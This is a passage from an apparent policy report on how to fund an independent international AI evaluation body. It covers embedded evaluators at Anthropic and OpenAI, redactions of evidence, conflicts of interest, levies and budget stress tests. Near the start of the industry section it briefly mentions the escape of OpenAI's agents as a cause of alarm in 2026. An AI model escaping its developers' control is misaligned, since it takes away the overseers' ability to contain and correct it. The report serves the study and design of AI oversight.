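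Readers of the report know which government funds it and can take that into account. But relying on one government makes the report easier to stop. If Britain pays nearly all the secretariat's costs, p in the earlier survival formula is close to 1, so a reserve covering six months of spending would last about six months after Britain withdrew.

Most of the experts would still have their university jobs, and past editions would remain available, but nobody would be employed to collect drafts, chase reviewers and get the next edition out on time. A sudden stop seems unlikely, since the institute has planned funding until March 2030. However, ministers could drop the report without cutting the institute's budget, just as they dropped the institute's work on bias. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio pledged continued support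 for this kind of reporting at a session on the report in February 2026. His commitment as chair would not replace the host institute's funding for staff.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered three other possible hosts. The network of national AI institutes was the most natural successor, but its future was uncertain. It now depends heavily on British money and coordination, so the decision that ended British support for the report might weaken the network as well. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has a strong record of similar work but does not include China. The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, is less politically contentious but has weaker funding.

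The UN could also take over the safety report. Carnegie warned that the report might become slower, less focused and less independent if one organisation ran both it and a broader UN assessment. The two would also share a host and perhaps donors, so a dispute over ODET's money could damage both. Separate reports cost more, but if one loses its funding or its reputation, governments still have the other.

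## Money from the AI industry: fees, levies and philanthropy

Companies that build advanced AI could pay for its evaluation far more easily than a foundation or a UN office, and they profit from the models that need testing. But they already choose most of their outside evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see, so paying for the work could give them even more control over it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

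According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported outside tests of its unreleased models since GPT-4. In September 2026, as alarm grew over the escape of OpenAI's agents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let some evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees.

Anthropic began giving independent researchers employee-level access in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access, and that it was also working with SecureBio, another non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but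 it can make them remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

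| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| What the company may ask to remove | Information in categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
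| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Remarks by employees need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is reasonable for flaws that criminals could use. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days to fix it, then publish whether or not it has been fixed. Without a fixed deadline, a company could use the delay to hold back an embarrassing result until after a launch.

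Some evaluators decline direct payment from AI companies but accept other support. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and a workspace. METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has used free computing credits from them. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

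That rule is harder to apply to Accenture. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and colleagues, cites Accenture's work for Anthropic as an example of an evaluation that a company commissions and pays for. Accenture also has a business group that helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. If Accenture judged those models harshly, it could lose sales as well as its evaluation contract.

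### What a company can do to an evaluator it doesn't pay

METR's first reports under the Anthropic arrangement appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

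They could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately, which nobody outside the company could have done without seeing the private report. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

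METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may well be the true reason, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to rivals and possibly dangerous. But the redactions left readers with only part of the basis for METR's conclusions. Readers had to take less on trust in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. There, METR said that further redactions had not removed anything important to its conclusions, except where noted.

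OpenAI's pilot drew criticism sooner. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo's staff would have to tell OpenAI before talking in depth with employees the company had not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that assessors could not read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

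By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

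Apollo was at least free to explain its conditions and limits publicly, a right it had insisted on and calls "meta-transparency" in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has a similar right and will also report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These rights demand little of a company and should be part of any agreement with a public evaluation body. They let readers judge how much a redaction matters, though they don't supply the missing evidence.

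Refusing a company's money doesn't make an evaluator independent of it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with an unqualified no, partly because Anthropic can end METR's role whenever it likes. That answer goes too far, since a company that removed METR after a damaging report would attract a lot of attention. But the company could quietly decline to renew the arrangement.

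### Charities with AI fortunes behind them

Evaluators that take no money from AI companies get much of their income from philanthropy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this makes the conflict of interest indirect but doesn't remove it. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that pay for evaluation groups, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluation groups.

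The article is about the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman links many of its members to money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give and has made AI one of its main concerns. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist charity. Some donors also invest in AI companies. A well-known example is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major donor to AI safety research, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

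Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the evaluators of those companies. METR's own policy has a similar test, in which staff imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

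Several donors, however, have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles, so they no longer gain personally when the price rises, and some former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman anticipates these replies but considers them beside the point, because the public judges the whole structure rather than each person's intentions. The article maps connections but does not identify any finding changed by a donor, and METR's November reports embarrassed a company in which people close to this movement had invested.

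It is also unclear which way the donors' influence would push the results. An investor might want reassuring results, but many of these donors give because they think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they might prefer alarming ones. Whatever the evaluators did, a company that failed a test could blame donors who fear AI, and if it passed, its critics could blame the donors' investments.

A public body could still take philanthropic money if no donor gave a large share of it and donors disclosed their holdings in AI companies. An endowment made up mostly of AI shares would be risky, because the body would grow richer as the companies it judged gained value, and a damaging finding could shrink the endowment.

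### Evidence that payers affect findings

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked, so if 50 in every 100 other studies found this, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would. They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

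These comparisons are observational. Companies may pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, in which case some of the gap would reflect real differences between the products. The evidence on side effects came from only four papers and was too uncertain to show a difference.

But the review also found that in sponsored studies the conclusions agreed with the data less often, which a preference for promising drugs can't easily explain. The sponsored studies were no less careful by the usual measures, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A sponsor can get a favorable result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or choosing a measure of success that suits it. An AI company could do the same by paying for a rigorous test of something its model is known to do safely.

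Credit ratings show the risk of having evaluators paid by the companies whose products they evaluate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, an arrangement known as "issuer pays". A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment was not the only cause, because the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

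An older change in how rating agencies were paid gives cleaner evidence. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival S&P still charged investors. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that S&P's were lower. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

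An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported figures just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of several hundred factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the new system, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories polluted less.

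This is the best evidence for a pooled fund, though it doesn't show which part of the system produced the result. The repeated measurements may have mattered more than the source of the fee, and in the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. Repeating a measurement may also be harder for AI than for chimney smoke, because a company may change its model between tests.

### Four ways to separate the payer from the reviewer

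Several institutions already judge an industry while living partly or wholly on its money.

| Institution | Who pays | Who collects | Who assigns the work | How a payer could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Listed companies and securities firms | The overseer | The overseer chooses which audits to inspect | Only by breaking the law |
| US drug regulator (FDA) | Drug companies, alongside taxpayers | The regulator | The regulator's managers | By not seeking approval, or by lobbying when the fees come up for renewal |
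| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | The institute | Scientific committees independent of the sponsors | By ending its contributions |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta | A trust | The board picks its own cases | By not adding money when the trust runs low |

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the case to show how an auditor can come to value a client too much to expose it. In response to Enron's collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 and required listed companies to fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, approves the board's budget.

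The fee funds only the overseer, the PCAOB. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An exact copy for AI would check the work of METR or Accenture but still let OpenAI and Anthropic choose which of them to invite. The fee also doesn't protect the overseer from politicians. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate passed the bill without that provision.

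Drug reviews are closer to what a public testing body would do. Since 1992, companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fees that help fund its reviews of new medicines. A company runs the clinical trials, but FDA staff judge the results. The company can't choose a more sympathetic reviewer or apply to another regulator in the same country.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, balances industry money with public money. It has separate committees to oversee and review research, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that both work independently of the sponsors. That structure faced a serious test in the 1990s, when industry groups disputed two large American studies that linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute arranged for outsiders to reanalyse the original data, partly with vehicle makers' money, and in 2000 they largely confirmed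 the result, which supported tighter rules on those companies' products.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what the company removes from its social networks, gets its money from a trust that Meta can't take back. The trust first received $130 million for six years, or about $22 million a year. It also holds the board members' contracts, which nobody can end without the trustees' consent. Meta can't punish a decision by stopping next month's salaries, but it can decline to add more money. The protection is strongest just after a payment and weakens as the balance falls.

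### Pooled funds for AI evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Companies would contribute a small fixed share of what they invest in general-purpose AI, and foundations could add to it. A non-profit administrator would choose and pay the assessors, and assign them to a different company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could start the fund without waiting for a law.

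The main attraction of that plan is speed. The founders of Germany's TÜV inspection associations did something similar after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865, and their inspectors later became part of the country's official safety system. But a company could leave the AI fund after a bad report, and one that never joined would save money while its competitors paid. A fund that started with the industry association's money would also have to show that the association had no say over its assessors.

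In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse, a new federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect an industry fee and assign auditors to companies. The proposal leaves testing to private firms because, in its authors' view, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise. The fee would still be optional, so a developer would have little reason to pay it unless customers, insurers or courts treated a clearinghouse audit as better than one the company had bought for itself.

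Kalkar and colleagues go further and would make companies pay. Their scheme, published in November 2026, works as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems are likely to need.
2. An oversight body decides which evaluators are qualified and checks their work, but does no evaluations itself.
3. A separately governed administrator collects the fees. Neither companies nor evaluators have a role in running it.
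4. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a test plan. An independent committee looks at their competence and security before it compares prices.
5. A company can object to the chosen evaluator if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. It can't pick a replacement.
6. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed stages of the work. Nobody earns more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

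The administrator would divide the money into five accounts. One would fund core evaluations, presumably the largest job. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests and responses to incidents. The other three would fund shared methods and training, public reports, and administration and appeals.

The reserve is the most useful of these ideas for an international body. A company might persuade an evaluator to drop a worrying result, or an evaluator might not want anyone else to check its work. Neither could veto a repeat test, because the administrator would release the reserve's money according to rules written in advance.

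The scheme has no figures yet, and it relies on several institutions that don't exist. It also places the administrator under the oversight body, so a government that captured the oversight body might soon control the money as well. All four of the scheme's designers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in a larger market for evaluations, though their argument doesn't depend on that interest.

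American states have created rules for evaluators before deciding how to pay them. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify independent evaluators but didn't require AI companies to use them. Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028. Unless the state also decides who assigns the auditors, that law could expand the market for evaluators that companies choose and pay, which is the arrangement that failed in credit ratings.

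### When a regulator needs its payers

A compulsory fee can still give an industry influence. The law authorizing the FDA's drug fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the agency negotiates with drug companies over what the money will achieve. Fees now cover most of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews, so if Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers.

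The companies have mainly used these talks to get faster decisions. Reviews had been very slow before 1992, and patients gained when useful drugs arrived sooner. But in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that the FDA had begun to approve many drugs just before its deadlines. These drugs had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as other drugs did. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the estimate was very uncertain, and FDA officials disputed the data. Still, deadlines are a plausible way for an industry to affect reviews without influencing any single decision. AI companies could bargain for a ten-day limit on evaluations, for example, which would give every evaluator less time to find problems.

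An AI evaluator would also have far fewer payers than the PCAOB, which collects from thousands of companies. Suppose five developers equally funded a body that spent $100 million a year and had a $44 million reserve. The reserve could cover one developer's missing payments for 2.2 years, but it would last just over five months if all five stopped paying together over a rule they disliked.

The way a levy is calculated can give the evaluator a conflict of interest. If companies pay a share of what they spend on AI, the evaluator's income rises as they build larger models. An evaluator that persuaded governments to halt a dangerous training run could cut its own budget. A fee for each test would be worse, because the body would need companies to keep releasing models and might hesitate to drop a test that no longer revealed anything. It would be safer to fix the total budget for several years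 and use company spending only to set each company's share.

Industry money does not always corrupt the body that receives it. Taxpayers fund the office that audits them, but few think it is lenient with them in return, because they can't choose their inspector or decide whether to pay. An AI levy would need to be about as hard to avoid as taxes are.

### Charging a company without the power to tax

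Member states would have to compel companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek to pay an international evaluation body's fees or levies. The body would have no tax inspectors or courts of its own, so without the states' help, a company could ignore its invoice and carry on as before.

Shipping has a working example in the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay people who suffer losses when tankers spill oil. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member country in a year owes a contribution to the main fund. Governments report how much each company received, and the fund bills the company directly. No finance ministry can hold the money back, because it never passes through one, and national law makes the bill enforceable. The system depends on honest and punctual reports, which some governments don't send.

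A company's home government may also resist. Canada planned to tax the revenue of large digital companies, many of them American. It dropped the tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks. Member states that charged American AI companies to fund an international evaluator could expect similar pressure. A single country would find that pressure hard to withstand, so member states would need to adopt the levy together and agree not to make separate deals.

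Even the European Union has had trouble collecting a much simpler fee. It charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions because the European Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt its calculation method. Meta had also objected that platforms with no profits paid nothing, which left the others with a larger share. A levy on AI profits would have the same gap, because a company can lose money for years while hundreds of millions of people use its models.

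The oil fund's approach may be a better basis for an AI levy. The fund charges for oil that arrives in a member country, wherever the oil came from and whoever profited from it. The levy could likewise depend on revenue from customers in member countries. The United States has never joined the main oil fund, but an American company that receives enough oil in a member country's port still has to pay. Similarly, OpenAI would owe money for its sales in Germany or Kenya even if the United States refused to join, and could avoid paying only by giving up those customers. The levy would miss models that companies use only internally, and it would collect little from developers who give their model weights away.

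## A funding plan for an evaluation body, tested with numbers

An evaluation body could combine a levy of this kind with state dues and grants, so that it would not lose all its funding if one source failed. The budget below is an invented example. The body spends US$200 million a year and keeps a reserve of US$100 million, enough for six months of spending.

| Source | Yearly income | Rule |
|---|---|---|
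| Dues from member states | $120 million | No state pays more than 20 percent of the dues, or $24 million |
| Levy on AI companies | $60 million | Member states make it compulsory |
| Grants | $20 million | Donors can't earmark them |

Because of the cap, no government provides more than 12 percent of the whole budget. The AI industry provides 30 percent, so it would be the largest payer if its companies acted together. The body's opponents would point this out. The best reply is that the levy is compulsory, so a company that dislikes a finding can't legally stop paying.

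### What testing would cost

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest guide to the right size. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year (about $89 million) and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. An international body could use national supercomputers only if a member offered them. It would also have to test models in more languages, repeat disputed results and help poorer members take part. Roughly twice the British budget seems reasonable, though it would be hard to prove that $150 million was too little.

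DSIT publishes a single figure for the British institute, without dividing it among staff, computing and premises. The division below is therefore an assumption.

| Spending | Yearly cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $90 million | 300 people at an average of $300,000, including pensions and other benefits |
| Computing | $60 million | $50 million for running models, $10 million for replacing the body's own machines |
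| Secure premises | $30 million | Guarded laboratories and protection against hackers |
| Outside work | $20 million | Repeat tests by other teams, training, travel and translation |

Most published tests cost far too little to justify $60 million for computing. *EarthVerse* (2026), a set of tasks about natural hazards and other earth science, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests advanced mathematics, cost $125,606 for nine models, or about $14,000 each. Failed runs took up 62 percent of that money, and an evaluator can't avoid the expense because nobody knows beforehand which runs will fail.

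Repeating evaluations adds to the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks that cost about $40,000, and estimates that running everything eight times would cost $320,000. A body that repeated the comparison eight times every month would still spend less than $4 million a year. That is consistent with the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, which estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

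Long tasks are much more expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested AI agents on hacking tasks with different limits on tokens, the fragments of text that models process. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could usually complete work that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete work that would take about 14 hours, so a tester who used only the lower limit would have badly underestimated them.

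The same researchers expect tasks that take a person a week to require billions of tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price *EarthVerse* used for Claude Fable 5, an attempt using a billion tokens would cost $50,000. If the body tested ten models a year on 20 such tasks, with five attempts per task for each model, the 1,000 attempts would cost $50 million.

This is the least certain figure in the budget. The price of running a model at a given level of ability falls quickly, and if it fell by 90%, the same tests would cost $5 million, though the testers would probably want to spend some of the savings on harder tasks. Shortcuts also help less than they used to. Evaluators could cut the computing for older question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but the best they can do for tests of agents is a factor of about 3.5.

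The body would need some machines of its own to study the internals of open-weight models. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) says AI chips last about four years on average, so replacing a $40 million cluster would cost about $10 million a year. The paper's proposed European laboratory, described earlier, would spend about €25 billion on data centres in its first three years because it would build advanced models as well as study them.

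Secure premises are the hardest item to price. Britain plans to spend £100 million on a new AI Biosecurity Lab, but that figure covers both the building and the science. The lab's other support sets a more worrying precedent. HM Treasury expects OpenAI and Anthropic to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the public money. An evaluator that relied on free credits could lose most of its computing as soon as it displeased the companies providing them. Paying list prices would avoid this, but much of the levy would then go back to the companies that paid it.

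### Testing the budget

Dividing the reserve by the yearly loss shows how long the body could continue without making cuts. The last column assumes it holds back $30 million, equal to four months' staff pay, in case it has to close.

| What happens | Yearly loss | Time left using the whole reserve | Time left holding back $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two largest states stop paying | 2 × $24 million = $48 million | 100 ÷ 48 = 2.1 years | 70 ÷ 48 = 1.5 years |
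| The levy brings in half as much | $60 million ÷ 2 = $30 million | 100 ÷ 30 = 3.3 years | 70 ÷ 30 = 2.3 years |
| Both happen together | $78 million | 100 ÷ 78 = 1.3 years | 70 ÷ 78 = 0.9 years |

Late payment would do less harm. If the two largest states paid nine months late and all other income arrived evenly, the body would have spent $150 million by the end of September but received only $114 million. The reserve would cover the $36 million gap and still hold $64 million. But if every state paid nine months late, the gap would be $90 million, and the body would have to use the money it had set aside for closing.

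The two largest payers would probably be the United States and China. If both stopped paying at the start of an American president's four-year term, the reserve would run out about halfway through it. The body would need a reserve of $192 million to last the full term. Alternatively, it could cut its spending by $23 million a year, or about 12 percent, from the start. That would reduce the yearly gap to $25 million, and the existing reserve would last all four years.

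The levy might halve if a court annulled the rules for calculating it or a large market withdrew. Member states would have more than three years to pass a corrected law, which should be enough.

The two losses could easily come together, because a US government that had stopped paying its dues might also threaten other countries with tariffs until they dropped the levy. The body could then halve its computing and save $30 million, which would extend the 1.3 years to 2.1. But it would have to give up many of the week-long tasks, which may be its most informative tests.

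### An all-voluntary body of the same size

A body that also spent $200 million a year but was funded entirely by gifts might get 30 percent of its income from one donor and have a $50 million reserve. If that donor left, the body would lose $60 million a year, and its reserve would cover the loss for about ten months (50 ÷ 60 years). The body with mixed funding could use its $100 million reserve to cover the loss of its largest state contributor, $24 million a year, for 4.2 years.

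The fivefold difference comes from the larger reserve and the cap on the largest share. Doubling the reserve doubles the time the body would last, and reducing the largest share from $60 million to $24 million multiplies that time by 2.5. A voluntary body with the same reserve and cap would last just as long as the treaty body.

A state that stops paying its dues under a treaty still owes them and may eventually pay, while a donor that stops giving owes nothing. When the United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023, it agreed to pay more than $600 million in unpaid dues. But money that arrives a decade late can't cover salaries in the meantime, so the founders should care at least as much about the cap and the reserve as about the treaty.

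### Whether companies could afford the levy

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion in a year. Even if Anthropic paid the whole $60 million levy by itself, that would be 0.09 percent of its annual revenue.

The industry could therefore pay for the whole body. Even a $200 million bill would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue. The levy is set lower because a body with no other income would collapse if the levy did. Companies might also resist a levy they could easily afford, as Meta and TikTok did when they went to court over the European Union's small supervisory fee. Capping each company's payment at 20 percent of the levy, or $12 million, would keep its share of the body's income small, but at least five companies would then have to pay to raise the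 full amount.

### Two years of money before the first judgement

The body would be weakest when it opened, with no record and an empty reserve. *Who Can Say No?* proposes two years of advance funding, which would help the body through that period. In this example, that would be $400 million. The proposal also limits each contributor to 20 percent.

The same commitment could fill the reserve. If the founders paid the full $200 million in the first year, and the body spent only half of it while it was still hiring, the remaining $100 million would become the reserve. The founding treaty would have to let the body keep unspent money.

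However, governments would pay for a long time before they could tell whether the body was any good. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a body that would dissolve after two years if no AI laboratory or investment fund had taken part. A treaty could include a similar promise to return any unspent money if no developer had given the testers access. That would protect taxpayers, but it would also let companies close the body by refusing to cooperate, so testing models that anyone can buy or download should count as access.

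### Pledges and replenishment rounds

Some international funds raise money in rounds that cover several years. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, asks donors for pledges every three years. Each round has a public target, and governments can see what others pledge, so offering very little is embarrassing.

But donors may pay their pledges late. In 2022 they pledged about $15.7 billion to the Global Fund. In 2025, when the money was arriving too slowly, the fund cut $1.43 billion from grants already under way. That November its next round raised $11.3 billion against a target of $18 billion. An evaluator that had signed contracts expecting to meet such a target would have struggled to pay for them.

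When a large donor pays late, others may withhold money too. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, lets donors hold back part of their payments when another donor falls behind, and some did so because of American arrears. This rule protects taxpayers in countries that pay on time, but it also increases the effect of one government's refusal to pay, so an evaluation body's treaty should not include it.

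The body could fix its dues for six years and stagger the renewals, with half the members deciding in the third year and the other half in the sixth. It would then never have to persuade every government at once, perhaps just after an unpopular finding. But a newly elected government might have to pay for several years under a promise it had opposed. Many parliaments also approve spending every year and can't bind their successors, so even a six-year pledge may be only a strong expectation of payment.

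### Notice before leaving

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest learning from CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding before they may leave. In the example, one of the largest payers would owe $168 million in dues over seven years. A state unsure about the body might prefer not to join.

A shorter commitment followed by two years' notice would be easier to accept. If the two largest states gave notice together and kept paying until they left, the body would receive another $96 million. It would have two years to find new members before it had to draw on the reserve, and more than four years in total before the money ran out.

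Such a rule doesn't guarantee payment. The United States gave the required year's notice before leaving the World Health Organization in January 2026, but it left without paying about $260 million in dues. The body should therefore treat payments during a notice period as uncertain and start looking for savings as soon as the notice arrives. The rule could also be criticized as undemocratic, because voters who had elected a government to leave would have to pay for two more years of membership.

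### Caps and rising costs

A cap on one donor's share can encourage other countries to pay. American law limits US contributions to the Global Fund to a third of the total, so other donors must give two dollars for every dollar the United States gives. The cap can also deepen a shortage, because the US limit falls when others give less.

In the example, the 20 percent cap applies to dues, and each state has its own limit. If one state left, the others would not have to pay less. The cap has two weaknesses. Close allies could still together provide most of the money, and a state at the cap might resent having the same vote as one that paid a few thousand dollars. Giving larger payers more votes would address that complaint but restore much of the influence the cap was supposed to remove.

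Indexation, an automatic yearly increase to match rising prices, would prevent the slow loss of purchasing power that zero nominal growth causes. But it would also take away one of the member states' regular chances to ask whether the body was wasting money.

An ordinary price index would suit salaries better than computing. At 3 percent, the $60 million for computing would rise by $1.8 million in a year, but the British researchers had to raise their limit twentyfold to see what newer models could do. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running one popular set of software problems now costs thousands of dollars for some models, although the average price has stayed fairly stable. A sensible plan would index pay automatically and have outside specialists recommend a new computing budget, higher or lower, every two years.

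### Endowments

An endowment would give the body the most freedom, but it would be expensive. At a 4 percent return, the body would need $500 million to replace the $20 million in grants and $5 billion to replace its whole income. If it spent the full return each year, inflation would reduce the endowment's real value.

Two existing endowments have given their owners only partial security. The Crop Trust, founded in 2004 to support seed collections around the world, was still far short of its $850 million endowment target after two decades. The United Nations University began in the 1970s with a $100 million pledge from Japan and takes no money from the UN's regular budget. Its endowment has helped it survive the UN's cash crises, but it still has to ask governments for much of its income.

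A prepaid trust would be more realistic. A foundation willing to give $20 million a year for six years could put the full $120 million into a trust at the start, much as Meta paid in advance for its Oversight Board. The foundation then couldn't take the money back if it disliked a finding. Kalkar and colleagues want an evaluation fund to have rules on refilling reserves, refunds and insolvency before it starts work, and the trust would need them too.

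Both arrangements make it harder to deal with a bad evaluator. If the body became careless, a donor who had already paid could only complain. So an endowment should probably cover only a few basic functions, such as publishing results and preserving old tests. A $75 million endowment could pay ten people indefinitely, and they could at least publish finished work if the body's other work stopped.

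### Publishing the terms and reviewing the work

Publishing the terms of every contribution would strengthen accountability, but it might lead some donors to give less. It would also let a hostile government see when the body most needed money, which is another reason to stagger the contributions' end dates.

*Who Can Say No?* suggests that the proposed body issue an annual statement of its funding, decisions and mistakes. It also suggests that funders not see a judgement early unless it is about them. An AI tester would need an exception for dangerous flaws, because a government might have to protect hospitals or power stations before the flaws became public. The tester could publish the date of each warning so that readers could check whether the findings had changed afterwards.

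Outside specialists should take part in the proposed fourth-year review. Some should come from countries that disliked the body's findings, and member states should not choose all of the specialists. Otherwise, a government that couldn't cut the budget itself might appoint reviewers who would recommend cutting it.

To avoid a budget deadlock like the climate panel's, the director should also be able to withdraw up to $50 million a year from the reserve without a vote. That would cover the loss of the two largest states' contributions. It would also let one official spend a great deal of money without permission, so an auditor should report each withdrawal to the members within a month.

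### If the largest states never join

The example works only if the United States and China accept a treaty under which they pay the most but get no special control. Other states also have to adopt the levy together and leave $100 million in the bank while their own hospitals and schools need money. The last two conditions are hard to meet, and the first looks very unlikely while the US government opposes anything that resembles global governance.

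Without those two countries, the body would lose $48 million in dues. If half the companies' taxable sales were there, it would also lose $30 million from the levy. Its income would be $122 million, and if it kept spending $200 million, the reserve would again last 1.3 years. To replace the missing dues, the remaining members would each have to pay two-thirds more, but some would already be at the cap.

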